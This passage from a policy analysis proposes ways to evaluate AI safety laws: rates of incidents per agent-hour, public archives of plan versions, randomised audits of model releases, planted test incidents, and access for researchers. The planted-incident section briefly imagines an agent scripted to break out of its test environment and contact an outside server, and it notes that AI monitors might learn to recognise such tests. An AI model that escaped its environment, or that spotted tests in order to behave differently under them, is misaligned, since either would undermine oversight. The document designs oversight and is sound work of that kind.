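Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure. Suppose developers report 40 grade 3 incidents in one year and 60 in the next, a 50% increase. If their AI agents ran for 10 million hours in the first year and 30 million in the second, the rate fell from 4 to 2 incidents per million agent-hours.

The law needs to define an agent-hour so that 1,200 agents running at once for an hour count as 1,200 agent-hours. A developer could lower its rate per agent-hour by leaving thousands of agents idle, so the law should count only hours in which an agent can act on other systems. Faster models also do more in an hour, and counting their actions would adjust for that.

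The four items on California's form don't include a usage figure, and neither do the Illinois duties that the National Law Review lists. Developers may regard usage as a trade secret because others could use it to estimate their sales and costs. The state could publish total usage and total incidents across all developers, which would give an industry-wide rate without revealing any one company's usage.

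### Keeping every version of the plan

An evaluator can't tell whether a developer followed its plan without knowing what the plan required at the time. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label. Three known versions could not be recovered. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions, but the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers couldn't check the list.

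A state could prevent this by requiring developers to deposit a dated copy of each version in a public archive. The archive would cost very little, since Zhu's whole collection has only 52 entries.

Zhu also argues that developers should have to list every changed commitment. SB 53 requires them to justify material changes, but a developer can give a reason for revising a plan without listing everything it revised. A marked-up copy shows every edit but not which ones matter. Zhu traced one revision of Anthropic's plan in which five of 61 commitments changed materially. The marked-up copy showed all five, but the company's other accounts did not clearly identify two of them.

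### Auditing model releases at random

Audits would provide the systematic check on compliance that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53. A state could find out whether audits work by choosing the releases to audit at random:

1. A developer tells the state that it is about to start the final safety tests on a new model.
2. The state draws at random whether that release will get a full audit before launch, and tells the developer.
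3. After launch, a separate team picks one commitment at random from the plan for every release, audited or not, and checks whether the developer fulfilled it.
4. The evaluator compares the share of fulfilled commitments in the two groups.

Suppose developers fulfil 60% of commitments without an audit and 85% with one. For 80% power, the number of releases needed in each group is:

*n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.60)² ≈ 46*

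If seven developers each make four covered releases a year, collecting 92 releases would take a little over three years. Checking more commitments per release would shorten this. Results for the same release tend to be similar, so ten checks on one release provide less information than ten independent checks. If their correlation is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 2.7 independent checks, and the study needs only 17 releases in each group, which would take a little over a year to collect.

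The calculation also treats releases by the same developer as independent, although they share staff and procedures. If the state audited all of some developers' releases and none of the others', with about 13 releases per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between releases by the same developer, the study would need about 100 releases in each group instead of 46. Drawing some of each developer's releases for audit avoids most of this increase, because every developer then contributes to both groups. But if audits work well at some developers and badly at others, seven developers are too few to show how audits would work elsewhere.

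The experiment could underestimate the effect of audits. A developer that improves its record-keeping for an audited model will probably keep the new system for the next model, even if nobody audits that one. The later check on every release may also encourage good behaviour. The state can limit this second effect by not fining developers for what the check finds, unless it reveals an immediate danger.

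Developers could also improve their scores by promising less. Reviewers should therefore score them against the version of the plan that was in force when testing began, and report separately whether commitments have weakened.

#### Is it fair to leave some releases unaudited?

The law's other duties would still apply to unaudited models, and a state with few auditors has to leave some releases without a full audit anyway. Both facts weaken the objection that the state would be withholding a safeguard from people who use those models. Greenstone argues that when a budget can't cover everyone, choosing at random is the most ethical option because it is transparent and free of politics. Abramowicz and colleagues add that a government that may impose a policy on everyone may generally impose it on a random subset.

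These arguments are weaker when officials have reason to think a particular model is dangerous. The state should audit such models regardless and leave them out of the experiment. It should also stop the experiment early if audits clearly prevent serious failures.

Illinois will require every large developer to have a yearly audit from 2028, so there will be no unaudited large developers to compare them with. The state could still choose at random which releases the auditors examine in depth.

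The developers will hire these auditors. The auditors must be free of financial conflicts, but they may still want to be hired again. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors were much less likely to pass factories that broke the limits, and the factories polluted less. A drafter could require that AI developers' auditors be assigned and paid the same way.

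### Planting test events

A random audit can't show how many incidents a developer fails to notice. To estimate that number, the state could have trusted testers plant harmless events that look like real incidents. For example, a tester could script an agent to break out of its test environment and contact a server that the tester controls, then see whether the developer's staff notice and decide to report it.

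If staff report 12 of 20 planted events, the estimated reporting probability is 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 36 to 81%, because 20 events are few. If the developer also filed 30 reports of real incidents, the estimated true number is:

*30 / 0.60 = 50*

The ends of the interval give a range of about 37 to 83 incidents. Because the testers know how many events they planted, this method, unlike detection-controlled estimation, does not have to infer the reporting probability from the records alone.

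The test can also show how many incidents staff miss and how many they notice but don't report. If staff noticed 15 of the 20 events (75%) and reported 12 of those 15 (80%), the developer would gain about as much from better monitoring as from better reporting.

The estimate is accurate only if planted events are as easy to notice as real ones. If staff report 60% of planted events but only 40% of real incidents, 30 reports of real incidents would mean that 75 occurred, but the estimate would be 50. The testers should therefore copy past incidents, including subtle ones, and vary when and where they plant them. The developer's monitoring may rely on AI models, which might learn to recognise the tests.

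A few people inside the company also have to know about the planted events, so that they can stop staff from shutting down a data centre or calling the police over a test. One of them would have to step in after staff decide to report the event but before the report reaches the state. If senior managers decide whether to report and know about the tests, the results will show how well staff notice incidents but not whether managers would conceal one.

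An evaluator needs many more events to tell whether the law improved reporting. Detecting a rise in the reporting probability from 60% to 80% takes about 79 planted events before the law and 79 after it. Seven developers would be enough if each had 11 or 12 planted events per round.

Reports from the public offer a cheaper way to check whether developers report incidents. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an evaluator could count how many of those incidents developers also reported. The state must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's, so a drafter should require it to keep both and match them.

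### What the laws collect and who can see it

| Law | What the government receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Plans, reports on new models and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly incident summary |
| New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | Plans and yearly reports from a new state office |
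| Illinois | Incident reports within 72 hours; yearly audit reports from 2028 | Plans, reports on new models, and audit summaries with redacted audit reports |
| EU code of practice | Incident reports; every update to a plan, with a list of changes | Less than in the three states, because plans go to regulators |

The EU code comes closest to creating a proper record of plan versions, but regulators hold that record. Illinois will offer the best public evidence on whether developers follow their plans, if redactions don't remove the findings. California's internal-use summaries are due every three months, but Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that a developer can set another reasonable schedule. Different schedules would make developers harder to compare over time.

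California's yearly incident summary combines all developers and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Breaking the total down by grade, by who noticed the incident and by whether the model was in internal use would make the summary much more informative without naming anyone.

California's data may also have gaps. The state can let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. If developers switched, the state's count of reports could fall to zero with no change in safety. A drafter should allow such an exemption only if the state receives copies of the federal reports.

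#### Giving researchers access

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from its public records law. The state may share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but researchers aren't among the recipients the statute lists. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could use.

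Greenstone recommends publishing evaluation data without names, which works well when the data cover thousands of factories. With five to eight developers, a reader could often guess which company a report described. It would be safer to let approved researchers study the full records inside the agency, as researchers already do with confidential injury data. Officials could have a fixed time to remove security details from a paper before publication, but should have no power to block its conclusions.

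### Setting a review date and the analysis in advance

The law should set a date for the evaluation and require the evaluator to publish which outcomes, comparisons and calculations it will use before it sees the data. Otherwise the evaluator could try several definitions of an incident and report the one that gives the largest fall in incidents. For the audit experiment, a date three or four years after the first draw would allow time for enough releases.

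Greenstone proposes that an independent board review each regulation and repeal those that fail, with automatic repeal if the board misses its deadline. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest that a law can specify in advance what will happen after each possible result of an experiment. Legislators on both sides of a disagreement about audits might then vote for the experiment, because each side expects to be proved right.

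Any such rule has to allow for an unclear result. If each group had 46 releases, and developers fulfilled 60% of commitments without audits and 65% with them, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of audits would run from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The law could then continue the experiment. It could extend full audits to every release if the whole interval was above zero, and end the audits if the interval ruled out a worthwhile gain.

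Automatic repeal makes sense for a costly audit program that a few years of data can test. Applying it to the whole law because nobody had shown a fall in catastrophes would be a mistake, since even the generous comparison in the previous section would need about 470 years of data to detect one.
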